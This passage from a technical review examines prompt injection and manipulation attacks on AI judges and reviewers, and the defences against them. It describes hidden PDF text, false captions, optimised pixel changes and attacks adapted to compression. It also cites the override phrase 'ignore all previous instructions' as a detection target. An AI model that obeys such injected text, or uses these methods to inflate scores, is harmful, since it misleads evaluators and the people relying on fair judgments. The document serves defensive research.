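SecPO, from October 2026, identifies a flaw in SecAlign's loss and fixes it. The reference $\pi_{ref}(\cdot \mid x_{inj})$ keeps the model close to its undefended version on exactly the inputs where that version follows the injected instructions. SecPO instead uses $\pi_{ref}(\cdot \mid x_{clean})$, the undefended model's behaviour with the injection removed. The researchers also trained on injections that an automated search had strengthened. On the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6, one adaptive attack succeeded 93.7% of the time after Meta-SecAlign's training, 60.9% with the stronger injections, and 13.3% with both the stronger injections and the new loss.

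One part of that evaluation resembles an attack on a judge, because the injected instructions were meant to change the model's answer to the user's own question. In one case, the model had to diagnose a patient, and the injection was an instruction to give a wrong but plausible diagnosis. Across 481 cases of this kind, the attack success rate was 58.8% on the undefended model, 55.1% after Meta-SecAlign's training and 12.3% after SecPO's.

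### Does training on text protect against drawn instructions?

SecPO's training data contained only text, but Chen and colleagues also tested the trained model with the attack from *Repeat-After-Me*, which writes an instruction on an image and keeps revising it. The table gives the share of cases in which the attack succeeded within 1,600 attempts.

| Attacker's aim | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign training | SecPO training |
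|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal private information | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Call a tool in a simulation | 96% | 77% | 0% |
| Misuse OpenClaw, a software agent | 80% | 92% | 0% |

Accuracy on ordinary questions about document images barely changed, from 96.0% to 95.2%. These results are the best evidence so far that separation learned from text can extend to images. Meta-SecAlign's figures show that this transfer isn't automatic, and the table doesn't show why one training method achieved it and the other didn't. The attackers wanted leaked data or tool calls, and a model may recognise those goals as illegitimate more easily than an attempt to get a higher mark. No independent group has yet confirmed the zeros, but the researchers have released the model, so a benchmark's operator could test it as a judge.

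Pixel perturbations need another approach, since they contain no sentence for the model to classify as data. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) notes that researchers have paid far less attention to this problem than to injections in text. *AVERT* (2026) searches the model's features for directions that carry the injected content, and removes them if the answer depends on them. An answer counts as dependent if its probability falls sharply without those directions, or if it is as likely under unrelated questions as under the real one. In white-box tests on four models, including Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA, the average attack success rate fell from 86–90% to at most 0.6%, and the models kept at least 96% of their ordinary performance.

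The attackers in those tests wanted conspicuous replies, such as links or advertisements. A judge's "Yes" is a likely answer to many unrelated questions, so the check that catches an advertisement could also flag an honest verdict and remove useful visual information.

### A priority order among instructions

StruQ recognises two kinds of input, while the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024, ranks several. The system message ranks above the user's message, and both rank above tool output. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. According to the StruQ paper, the hierarchy generalises StruQ's design, and OpenAI built it into GPT-4o mini.

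That model was the easiest to manipulate in the grading trials by Wanjura and colleagues, but this doesn't prove that the hierarchy fails. A priority order can help only if the submission ranks below the rubric, and an operator who pastes both into one message gives them the same rank.

Image judges often receive the criteria and the submission in the same message. In the prompts that Hwang and colleagues used for FRAME, the system message contains only an instruction to be a strict and fair evaluator. The user message contains the criteria, the generation instruction and the image. Moving the criteria into the system message is easy and would at least rank them above the rest of the input. It wouldn't have changed FRAME's results much, because the captions in that study contained no instructions to the judge.

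### What FRAME's judge did when warned

Hwang and colleagues tested two other prompts on GPT-4.1-mini, in every domain except outdoor scenes. One was the standard prompt with an added sentence telling the judge to disregard superficial or stylistic changes that don't materially affect how well the image fits the instruction. The other asked the judge to explain its reasoning step by step before scoring. The table shows the average clean score out of 5 and the percentage change that each manipulation caused.

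| Manipulation | Standard prompt | Warning added | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean score) | 1.36 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Whole instruction written on the image | +5.8% | +5.3% | +6.0% |
| One keyword | +6.6% | +6.2% | +5.6% |
| "Reference Image" | +2.3% | +2.3% | +3.7% |
| Black border | +10.4% | +10.1% | +7.4% |
| Higher brightness | +5.9% | +6.2% | +5.7% |
| Shifted mid-tones | +6.2% | +6.5% | +4.6% |
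| Boxes around objects | −1.0% | +1.4% | +4.1% |

The warning made the judge slightly stricter on all images, but the manipulated ones kept almost all of their advantage. A captioned image scored 1.34 with the warning, about the same as a clean image without it.

Asking the judge to reason first barely changed the number of points the border added, which fell from 0.14 to 0.13. The percentage inflation fell from 10.4% to 7.4%, but much of that drop came from the higher clean score. The written instruction added 0.11 points when the judge reasoned first, up from 0.08 under the standard prompt. Boxes became more effective, perhaps because they direct the judge's attention while it reasons, as Hwang and colleagues suggest.

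Even the small reductions may be due to chance. The researchers tested all three prompts with the settings that had raised scores most under the standard prompt, which tends to make scores in the standard column higher than in the others. The table also has no error bars.

The test was also narrow. The warning doesn't mention text on the image, and nothing in it would lead a judge that counts a caption as a sign of a good match to class the caption as superficial. An instruction to ignore added text unless the request calls for it might work better, at least for images whose requests don't call for any.

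### A judge can obey only its operator and still be wrong

A more precise warning would still leave a problem that even perfect separation could not solve. The problem arises in the earlier example of the generator that was asked to draw two green boats and drew grey ones.

1. The judge carries out only the operator's task, which is to decide whether the picture shows two green boats.
2. To do so, it has to use the contents of the picture as evidence. Lettering belongs to those contents, and a judge that disregarded all of it couldn't assess signs or posters.
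3. The word "green" painted on a grey hull bears on the question and commands nothing.
4. The judge can therefore count the word as evidence and give a false score without having obeyed anyone but the operator.

The judge could therefore go wrong, though it won't necessarily. A careful person would read the word, look at the hull and mark the colour as wrong, because they can weigh a claim against what the picture shows. None of the training described above teaches this ability, since every attacked example in StruQ, SecAlign and SecPO contains an instruction for the model to ignore.

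Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, make the same distinction for AI models that examine seized computers and phones. A suspect can plant a command that acts on the model, or can falsify the evidence itself. Falsified evidence can mislead a human examiner too, and it contains no instructions for defences to detect. Chen and colleagues make a similar point at the end of their work on SecPO. They note that a false bug report might lead an agent to install an attacker's software without telling it to, and they leave such cases to future research.

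FRAME's false "Reference Image" label tests whether text that contains no command can steer a judge. The label raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's average scores in all five domains, by 7% to 37%, with the average for outdoor scenes going from 2.86 to 3.44 out of 5. Separation would not have prevented these increases, because there was no command to block. However, the same label lowered GPT-4o's averages. The label's claim also may not have caused LLaVA's increases, since a plain black border raised its scores for indoor scenes by 21% and Hwang and colleagues didn't test neutral words for comparison.

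Other false claims have failed as well. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Thornton, who planted comments in computer code stating that someone had already audited it. The comments didn't significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. This doesn't rule out a small effect, but it is evidence against the idea that models accept whatever a submission says about itself. In RobustMLLMJudge, too, a sentence declaring an unsafe image harmless usually lowered the image's safety score.

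The claims that failed ("already audited", "harmless" and GPT-4o's "Reference Image") are all assurances about the submission that don't describe its contents, so a judge can ignore them and assess the contents directly. A caption that repeats the request names what the judge is looking for, and in FRAME it raised every average. In Shalankin's street photographs, however, a plain score label raised one small model's ratings even though it described nothing in the picture. An operator who finds that a judge ignores one false claim therefore can't assume that it will ignore another.

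## Screening and cleaning submissions before judging

An operator can also clean or screen submissions before the judge reads them. Cleaning alters every submission to try to destroy any manipulation in it. The operator doesn't have to accuse anyone, but cleaning can also destroy content the judge needs to see. Screening flags suspicious submissions without changing them, which keeps the evidence intact but can flag an honest author.

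Each cleaning method blocks some manipulations and leaves others untouched:

| Method | What it blocks | What it leaves | What it can destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging page images instead of extracted text | Text hidden from the page | Visible words, pixel changes | Some of the judge's ability to combine facts from different passages |
| Deleting text-layer words that OCR can't find on the page | Text hidden from the page | Visible words, pixel changes | Accessibility text, words that OCR misreads |
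| Erasing or replacing words in an image | False captions, visible commands | Pixel changes | The content of posters, charts and signs |
| Resizing or recompressing an image | Some pixel changes, very small lettering | Legible words | Fine detail |

### Judging the page instead of the text layer

An operator can keep white-on-white text from the judge by sending only page images. Liu and colleagues measured how this affects accuracy. On the original questions about their 191 documents, the six models' scores with page images were 93% to 102% of their scores with typed text. They then added one question per document that required two separate passages. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 59.2 with typed text to 36.7 with page images, and GPT-5-nano's fell from 86.7 to 77.5. The other four models' scores changed by about 3% or less. A reviewer often has to compare a claim in one place with a result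 in another, so an operator should test its own model on such questions before switching to page images.

Rendering also protects the judge only if the judge receives the image. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) checked which tools pass on white text and found that ChatGPT and the parser PyMuPDF did. Mistral OCR did when given the PDF but not when given an image of the page, so even a tool sold as OCR may read the text layer. Gemini didn't pass on the text, although Torrielli and colleagues later found that Gemini usually followed hidden instructions.

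Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, identified 25 ways to make a PDF's extracted text differ from its visible pages. Each of the seven commercial services they tested was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of them. Whether a method worked depended mainly on the software that prepared the document, so the same model could receive different text through a chat website than through an API. One chat website passed on hidden text only from longer PDFs, apparently because it switched to text extraction for them. An author could exploit such a switch by adding an appendix. Operators can avoid the problem by converting every page to an image themselves.

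Some of the 25 methods use no invisible text. For example, a PDF can store replacement text for a passage, a feature meant for accessibility and copying. In one of Liu and Ming's examples, the page shows the word "SAFE" while the extracted text contains "FRAUD". A filter for invisible text misses this, but a judge that reads page images sees "SAFE", as a person does.

### Comparing the text layer with the page

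An operator who wants to keep the text layer can check it against the page. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a tool that does this in four steps:

1. It searches each block of extracted text for passages that resemble known commands, such as a request for a positive review.
2. It renders the small area of the page that each suspicious block occupies.
3. It runs OCR on that image.
4. It raises an alarm if suspicious words from the text layer are missing from the OCR output.

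If $T$ is the set of words in the block, $O$ the set that OCR finds and $S$ the set of suspicious words, the tool raises an alarm when

$$S \cap (T \setminus O) \neq \varnothing$$

An operator could instead clean the file by deleting every word in $T \setminus O$. But many harmless files contain mismatches. Scanning software adds an invisible text layer that may contain errors, authors add text for screen readers, and OCR misreads unusual characters. PhantomLint ignores mismatches that don't resemble a command. It also doesn't flag papers about prompt injection, because their example commands are visible on the page.

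Murray ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted by the 2025 ICML conference. It flagged three, all wrongly, for a false positive rate of about 0.09%. OCR had failed on non-English characters in two of them and on very small type in the third. The tool also flagged all 113 real documents in a collection of CVs, preprints and other files with hidden commands. It took about 68 seconds per conference paper on a laptop, so 10,000 papers would take one such machine about eight days.

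The perfect detection rate is limited evidence of how well PhantomLint works, because Murray found most of the 113 documents by searching the web for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which is also on the tool's default list of ten phrases. A hidden command in different words might escape both the search and the tool. ICML's organisers had reported hidden commands in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none. The final versions may no longer have contained them, or the tool may have missed them.

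PhantomLint also compares words without regard to their order, so it would probably miss the PDFs that Liu and Ming describe. A parser reads the columns of these PDFs in the wrong sequence, which changes the meaning without adding a word.

### Erasing words from an image

Unlike SVG code, a photograph doesn't mark which parts are text, so software first has to find the lettering. It can then cover the words, replace them, or inpaint the area, which means filling it with plausible background.

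*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) compared ways of cleaning 600 images that contained misleading words. Two vision-language models answered questions about the images, with an average accuracy of 88.9% without the misleading words and 57.1% with them. Blurring, shrinking, rotating or otherwise restyling the words raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while deleting them or changing their meaning raised it to 86.6%.

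Deletion is a poor choice when the words matter. Lu and colleagues' own method, also called QuISE, replaces the words that might affect the answer with irrelevant ones. It makes two edited images with different replacements and asks the model the same question about each. With $y_0$ as the answer for the submitted image and $y_1$ and $y_2$ as the answers for the edited ones, the final answer is

$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} y_1 & \text{if } y_1 = y_2 \text{ and both are valid} \\ y_0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

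If a question asks what a sign says, the two edited signs should produce different answers, so the original answer stands. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this rule preserved 80% of the model's performance on questions that require reading, compared with 40% for a single edit without the rule. Across four models, QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors that misleading text had caused, and it introduced errors into about 1% or less of the answers that were correct despite that text.

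The rule could fail on a judge's yes-or-no questions. Suppose a generator was asked to draw a shop with an "Open" sign and did so correctly. The judge is asked whether the sign reads "Open", and the correct answer is "Yes". Each of the two edits changes the word on the sign, so the judge answers "No" both times, and these matching answers override the correct one. Lu and colleagues' reading tests don't address this case because they used open-ended questions.

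An operator can reduce the damage by erasing text only when the request doesn't call for any. The evaluated party can't influence that choice, because the operator supplies the request. Even then, if a generator adds garbled lettering that nobody requested, inpainting removes a flaw that should lower its score. This kind of cleaning is rarely suitable for charts, posters and worksheets, because the judge needs the words.

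Operators can also leave the image unchanged and give the model an OCR transcript alongside it. *Repeat-After-Me* tested three versions of this against instructions written in images. The table gives the attack success rate on each of three models.

| Defence | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Transcript with suspected instructions removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
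| The same, plus a warning about instructions found only in the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Full transcript between two reminders that it is untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Removing instructions from the transcript had a limited effect, probably because the model could still read them in the image. The researchers did not test these defences against adaptive attacks. A false caption contains no instruction, so it would probably stay in all three transcripts.

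### Resizing and recompression

Lossy compression targets a different weakness. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block by 64 numbers, which represent coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds each number $c$ to a multiple of a step size $q$:

$$\hat{c} = q \cdot \text{round}(c/q)$$

With a step size of 20, compression rounds a value of 43 to 40. If a perturbation has raised the value to 48, it still rounds to 40, which removes that part of the attack. But a perturbation that raises it to 51 produces 60, so compression turns a change of 8 into one of 20. An attacker who knows the step size can aim for changes of this kind.

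Compression helps somewhat against attackers who haven't planned for it. In the PaperGuard tests from *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, resizing the altered figures reduced the score inflation they caused by about 10%, and JPEG compression reduced it by about 18%. Each reduction was nearly the same for all three attack methods.

How well compression removes adversarial changes depends heavily on its strength. *PrivMark* (2026) adds faint pixel changes to an image to stop models from revealing private information. LLaVA-1.5 refused 72.7% of requests about protected images and 2.8% about unprotected ones. Shrinking the protected images by a tenth left the refusal rate at 71.2%. Mild compression reduced it to 44.8%, and strong compression to 23.7%. Strong compression also visibly degraded the images, which is a serious drawback when the judge is rating image quality.

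Attackers can recover some of their lost success by planning for compression. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) notes that JPEG works as a defence only if the attacker hasn't included it in the attack. In *DRIFT* (2026), which tested models that control robots, strong compression cut one attack's success rate to 2%, but the rate rose to 28.7% when the attacker included compression in the optimisation. Wang and colleagues found a worse result for an image judge, which gave manipulated images a higher average score with JPEG than without it when the attacker had prepared for JPEG.

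Image changes that aren't limited to faint noise may survive cleaning even if the attacker hasn't prepared for it. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), an attack of this kind succeeded against two robot models 90% and 100% of the time under the strongest compression tested. Judges do different tasks from robots, so these rates don't apply to them, but compression probably also fails to stop some attacks of this kind on judges.

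### Searching for known attacks

The researchers behind PaperGuard turned to screening after finding that warnings were ineffective. A warning about hidden instructions lowered the attack success rate on three reviewing models by at most five percentage points, and it lowered the scores for clean papers as well. Their detector works in four steps:

1. Software splits the paper into chunks, which are short stretches of text or single figures.
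2. An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, and does the same for each entry in a registry of known attacks.
3. For each known attack $a$, a search retrieves the $k$ chunks whose vectors are most similar to it.
4. A language model checks whether any retrieved chunk contains an active instruction or merely discusses one. The system flags the paper if at least one does.

With $e_x$ as the vector of chunk $x$ and $e_a$ as that of the attack, the retrieval step is

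$$K(a) = \operatorname{TopK}_{x}\; \cos(e_x, e_a)$$

On text, the detector flagged 92.9% of manipulated papers (its recall) and no clean ones. The researchers also tested it on 17 of the arXiv manuscripts that Lin had identified. It found the hidden instructions in all 17, while GPT-4o, prompted to look for manipulation, found them in 11. A general moderation service found none. Such services look for toxic content, which doesn't include polite requests for a good review.

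The registry limits what the search can look for, but less strictly than a list of forbidden phrases. The search always returns $k$ chunks, even from a clean paper, so it will retrieve a new instruction that resembles a known attack more than most of the paper does. A command to praise a paper on enzymes will usually stand out from paragraphs about enzymes. This may explain why the detector found all 200 papers that contained ten reworded instructions, even though those instructions were further from the registry than the other attacks.

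An author can still influence the review without an instruction, for example by rewriting the abstract to exaggerate the results. The language model would find no command there to confirm. The 17 real manuscripts were also a fairly easy test, because Lin had found them by searching for typical phrases and many of the instructions were nearly identical.

The method makes less sense for optimised pixel changes, which contain no instruction. The researchers count an altered figure as detected if the search matches it to a known pattern from the right attack family. But a nearest-match search also returns a match for a clean figure, and the paper doesn't explain how the detector decides that a figure is clean.

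### Checking PaperGuard's figures

The researchers describe three test sets of equal size: clean papers, papers with known attacks and papers with unknown attacks. Two thirds of the papers are therefore manipulated. If $R$ is the recall and $F$ the false positive rate, the accuracy should be

$$A = \frac{2R + (1 - F)}{3}$$

The table compares this with the reported accuracy. For figures, it is unclear whether the paper's rates of "1.00" and "0.10" are percentages or fractions, so the last column shows both readings.

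| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Reported accuracy | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: moderation service | 0% | 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Text: prompted model | 100% | 100% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Text: BERT classifier | 0% | 35% | 38.5% | 21.7% |
| Text: embedding classifier | 0% | 12% | 64.5% | 29.3% |
| Text: chunk search | 92.9% | 0% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| Figures: prompted model | 90.0% | "1.00" | 35.6% | 93.0% if 1%, 60.0% if 100% |
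| Figures: embedding classifier | 0% | "0.10" | 72.5% | 33.3% if 0.1%, 30.0% if 10% |
| Figures: chunk search | 90.3% | "0.10" | 93.5% | 93.5% if 0.1%, 90.2% if 10% |

Four of the eight accuracy figures can't be right if the other numbers are. A detector that finds no manipulated papers can be correct only on the clean ones, so its accuracy can't exceed 33.3%. The text classifiers' figures of 38.5% and 64.5% would require test sets with 59% and 73% clean papers, so no single set could produce both.

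The chunk search does better, because its accuracy roughly fits on text and fits a false positive rate of 0.1% on figures. However, the paper's prose treats "1.00" as 100% for the prompted model. It describes "0.10" as modest for the embedding classifier, which suggests 10%, but as near zero for the chunk search. The column evidently mixes units, and only the accuracy figure supports the lower rate.

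The prompted model's results also vary implausibly between tests. In the main text test, it flagged every clean paper, so its perfect recall is uninformative. In the test with reworded instructions, it flagged no clean papers and still found 95% of the manipulated ones. It also flagged only 11 of the 17 real manuscripts, whereas a detector that flags everything would have flagged them all. The prompt or the model must have changed between tests, so the main comparison may understate how well a prompted model can do.

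The chunk search also lost its perfect record on clean papers, with a false positive rate of 2% in a test with computed gibberish and 5% in one with reworded instructions. It did clear all 30 papers on adversarial machine learning, which naturally contain the vocabulary of attacks. But with no errors in $n$ papers, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, which is 10% here. The paper also reports a false positive rate of 0% for the 17 real manuscripts, but the test it describes included no clean papers on which to measure one.

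### Inspecting the file as well as its words

PaperGuard's detector examines extracted text, which usually lacks the words' colour, size and position. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) built a detector that also uses these properties, and they trained and tested it on generated one-page PDFs. It found 971 of the 973 test files with hidden instructions, while PromptGuard, a text classifier from Meta, found only about 25% from the extracted text.

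The detector wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files, or 4%. Half of the harmless files were originals, and the other half were variants made to check that the detector wasn't just recognising signs of editing. Its accuracy on the manipulated files and harmless variants was 95.9%, which implies 79 or 80 errors. At least 77 of the 78 false alarms must therefore have been variants, so the detector wrongly flagged about 8% of them. It might also wrongly flag real documents with unusual formatting.

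Another detector, which used only word frequencies, scored perfectly by picking up markers that the generator had left in the test files. Other synthetic tests could have the same flaw. The main detector also struggled with some text-hiding methods that were not in its training data. For instructions spelled out as acrostics, it rated the manipulated file as more suspicious than its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

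### How many honest authors would a detector flag?

The ambiguity over "0.10" matters a lot in practice because most authors are honest. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 submissions and 1% are manipulated. At the 90.3% recall reported for figures, the detector would find about 90 of the 100 manipulated submissions. It would also wrongly flag about 10 of the 9,900 honest submissions if the false positive rate is 0.1%, or 990 if it is 10%.

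If $\pi$ is the share of submissions that are manipulated, the chance that a flagged submission really is manipulated is

$$P(\text{manipulated} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

This gives 90% at the lower rate and 8% at the higher one. The 5% rate from the test with reworded instructions would wrongly flag 495 authors. Manipulation may also be rarer than 1%. If only 0.1% of submissions are manipulated, about half of the flags would be wrong even at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

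A false alarm does less harm when a person can check it. PhantomLint and the chunk search both flag particular words, which an editor can find in the file within minutes. An alarm about pixel changes gives the editor nothing to see, so an honest author would find it hard to refute.

Even when an editor confirms that a file contains hidden text, the author may not have put it there. In 2026, ICML's organisers hid instructions in the copies of papers they sent to reviewers, to catch those who used chatbots. A detector run on those copies could have flagged papers by innocent authors.

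## Making the judge itself harder to steer

Some manipulated submissions will get past any cleaning or screening method and reach the judge. Operators can make the judge harder to steer by changing its prompt, its training or the way they combine its verdicts.

### Choosing a prompt template

A new prompt template needs no training and usually no extra model calls. In a survey of 45 studies of judge security, Al Masoud and colleagues report that the choice of template alone can shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points. They attribute this figure to RobustJudge, a benchmark for text judges that Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) present in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*.

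In the benchmark's translation test, a judge compares a reference translation with a deliberately poor one that contains an attack. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the attack succeeds whenever the judge doesn't choose the reference. The table gives the success rate of one fixed attack with three existing templates and a fourth the researchers optimised.

| Judge | Short prompt | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Optimised |
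|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 49.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 1.7% |

No template was best for every model. Llama failed in 73.3% of comparisons when given Google's template but in none when given the Arena-Hard template, while Mistral did much worse with Arena-Hard. Some of these failures may be ordinary mistakes, since a weak judge can prefer the poor translation without any attack, and the table doesn't include results without an attack.

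To optimise a template, Li and colleagues divided it into six parts, such as the judge's role, the criteria and the request for an explanation. They changed one part at a time and kept the version that let the fewest attacks through. The resulting template helped Mistral considerably, but OpenChat, the model they had used for the optimisation, did worse with it than with any of the others. They nevertheless conclude that it consistently outperforms existing templates. OpenChat's result may be due to their tuning the template on a single language pair. An operator should therefore test a template on its own judge and its own kind of submission.

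Defensive wording had little effect in the same benchmark. Attacks succeeded about 60% of the time without a defence, and 61% to 64% with delimiters, a warning, or a reminder of the task.

### Specialised judges and other protocols

Training a model specifically to judge doesn't seem to protect it. When Li and colleagues had judges score single answers, attacks succeeded 75.6% of the time on general-purpose models and 75.5% on models fine-tuned as judges. These rates are hard to interpret, though, because of how the researchers define success. They compute

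$$\Delta = 0.1\,(s' - s) - (e' - e)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the judge's scores out of 10 before and after the attack, and $e$ and $e'$ are automatic estimates of the answer's real quality. Any positive $\Delta$ counts as a success. Suppose the judge gives the answer 3 both times, while the quality estimate falls from 0.40 to 0.38. Then $\Delta$ is 0.02, and the attack counts as successful even though the score hasn't changed. The average size of $\Delta$ is more informative, and by that measure the specialised judges did worse, at 0.28 compared with 0.13.

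The evidence from images supports the same conclusion. The pixel changes that Wang and colleagues computed also raised scores from specialised evaluators derived from the attacked models. Dividing the judgement into many small questions didn't help either, because the attack was optimised on such questions.

Comparing submissions may be safer than scoring them one at a time. Al Masoud and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Raina and colleagues, in which adding a short phrase to a text was much better at raising its absolute score than at helping it win comparisons. Li and colleagues also found that attacks on one judge generally succeeded less often as the number of candidates grew. But the advantage is limited. According to the survey, JudgeDeceiver made judges choose the attacker's answer 89% to 99% of the time, and in FRAME a small bias was enough to change which of two similar images won.

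### Training on manipulated submissions

In adversarial training, a developer trains the judge on manipulated submissions together with the scores they deserve. With $v$ as the image, $t$ as the text it should match, $s$ as a score from human raters and $\mathcal{T}$ as a set of manipulations, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \big(J_\theta(T(v), t) - s\big)^2\Big]$$

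In adversarial training, an inner step searches for the manipulation that causes the largest error, and an outer step adjusts the judge's weights to reduce that error. The method takes a lot of compute because the search has to run throughout training. The developer also needs access to the weights and has to repeat the training after switching to a new base model.

SecPO's results on injected text instructions suggest that stronger examples alone may not be enough. An adaptive attack still succeeded more than half the time until the researchers also changed the training objective.

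For text overlays, the training set could include images that don't match their request but have the request written across them, labeled with low scores. It would also need posters and signs that correctly include text the request asks for. Otherwise the judge could reduce its training error by ignoring all text, and would then score images that correctly include requested text wrongly. Training may not protect the judge against manipulations unlike those in $\mathcal{T}$, so a judge trained on text overlays could remain vulnerable to pixel changes.

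### Reducing the influence of written words

A more targeted change is to disable the attention heads that carry information from written words. This made CLIP more robust in the experiment that Shalankin summarises. It adds almost no overhead at run time, but it requires access to the model's weights and an experiment to find the right heads.

A judge sometimes has to read, but a protocol that asks many small questions could restrict when it does. For the picture of two green boats, the operator could disable the heads for questions about colour and number, so that the word "green" on a grey hull would have less influence on the answer about colour. For a request that includes a shop sign, the operator could leave the heads on for the question about the sign's wording.

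This is a proposal based on results from a classifier. LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder, so it would be a natural first model to test. Other judges may process written words differently, and their language models might recover the words from whatever information remains.

### When a committee helps

An operator can also ask several models for a verdict and follow the majority. If a manipulation steers each of three judges with probability $p$, independently of the others, it wins the vote with probability

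$$P_3 = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

At $p = 20\%$, this gives 10.4%, about half the risk with one judge. If all three judges share the same weakness, so that the same 20% of submissions steer each of them, the committee also fails 20% of the time. In an intermediate case, each judge still fails 20% of the time, but 10% of submissions steer all three and the remaining failures are independent. The committee then fails 13.1% of the time.

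A majority also makes things worse if the manipulation usually works. At $p = 60\%$, three independent judges fail 64.8% of the time.

Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), reports results for committees that judge text. The attack was an automated search, which counted as successful if it moved a score by at least two points or changed the outcome of a comparison. The table gives the attack success rates with 95% confidence intervals.

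| Judge or defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B alone | 73.8% ± 6.1 |
| Three filters combined | 42.1% ± 6.8 |
| Committee of 3 | 39.4% ± 6.8 |
| Committee of 5 | 26.8% ± 6.1 |
| Committee of 7 | 19.3% ± 5.5 |

The intervals for five and seven models overlap, so the benefit of adding the last two is uncertain. Maloyan adapted the results from an earlier publication, so they don't independently replicate it.

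The improvement must have come from the other committee members resisting the attack better than Gemma, because a majority vote of three independent judges with Gemma's 73.8% failure rate would fail 83% of the time. If the other two members failed independently at the same lower rate, that rate would have to be about 30% to produce the three-model result. Yet the same kind of attack succeeded 43% to 72% of the time on the four other models Maloyan tested individually. If the search used only Gemma's scores, an attacker who could query the whole committee would probably do better.

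Maloyan attributes the gain to differences between the models, and reports that committees from a single model family helped much less in preliminary experiments. This suggests that a committee of image judges would work best against optimised pixel changes, which transferred well within the Qwen family but hardly affected GPT-5. It would probably help less against false captions. In FRAME, the written instruction raised the average scores of all eight judges, so their combined score would have risen too.

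When combining numerical scores from several judges, the median is safer than the mean. If three judges give 4, 4 and 9, the median is 4 and the mean is 5.7. But if a caption raises all three scores by one point, the median also rises by one point. A committee of three needs three times as many model calls as a single judge.

### Judging several altered copies

Instead of asking several models, an operator can ask one model about several versions of the same submission. It might crop or resize an image in $k$ slightly different ways and use

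$$\tilde{J}(v,t) = \operatorname{median}\big(J(T_1(v),t), \ldots, J(T_k(v),t)\big)$$

Pixel changes that depend on exact positions may fail on most of the copies. This method resembles the smoothing Kim and Sim applied to reward models during training, but it is used when the judge scores. Each copy adds a model call.

Repetition mainly reduces random variation in the scores and doesn't remove a bias that affects every copy. In RobustMLLMJudge, random cropping removed much of the score inflation, but very little once the attacker had planned for it. Taking more random crops wouldn't solve this, because such an attacker optimises for the typical crop, and extra crops only make the estimate of the typical score more precise. A legible caption also survives most cropping and resizing.

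An operator could also score a copy of the image with the words erased and compare the two scores. A much lower score for the copy would show that the words affected the judgment, but not that they were deceptive, since erasing a shop sign that the prompt asked for should lower the score too. A large drop is therefore a reason to have a person check the image, not to lower its score automatically.

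### Why fixed attacks make a weak test

A low success rate against fixed attacks shows only that those attacks usually fail. The evaluated party can study the defence and change its attack after each failure, and it needs only one that works.

Repeated attempts also matter. If each new wording has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

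$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker who learns from failures can do better than random guessing.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that RobustJudge doesn't include attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence. They did adapt an attack to PAI-Judge, a commercial judging service from Alibaba Cloud. Their standard attacks hardly changed its scores for one flawed answer. With an attack adapted to the service and padded with irrelevant text, the overall scores ranged from about 4 to 8 out of 10, depending on length. This single example can't show how often the service fails.

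### What PIArena and PISmith found

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published defences on 13 text datasets. The tasks included answering questions, summarising documents and completing code. The injected instructions were to produce outputs such as advertisements or false error messages. The table gives averages over all the datasets. The second column shows how well the system did its normal task without an attack, and the columns after it show the attack success rate.

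| Defence | Normal performance | Fixed attack, combined tricks | Fixed attack, plain instruction | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 56% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 4% | 11% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 7% | 4% | 21% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 37% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 50% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 26% | 45% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 25% | 30% | 92% |
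| AttentionTracker | 15% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 27% | 79% |

PISanitizer worked very well against fixed attacks but failed against the adaptive one. AttentionTracker stopped nearly every attack but also blocked most harmless inputs. SecAlign++ offered the best compromise, although normal performance was 16 points lower than without a defence. It is a separately trained model, so some of that loss may come from its base model.

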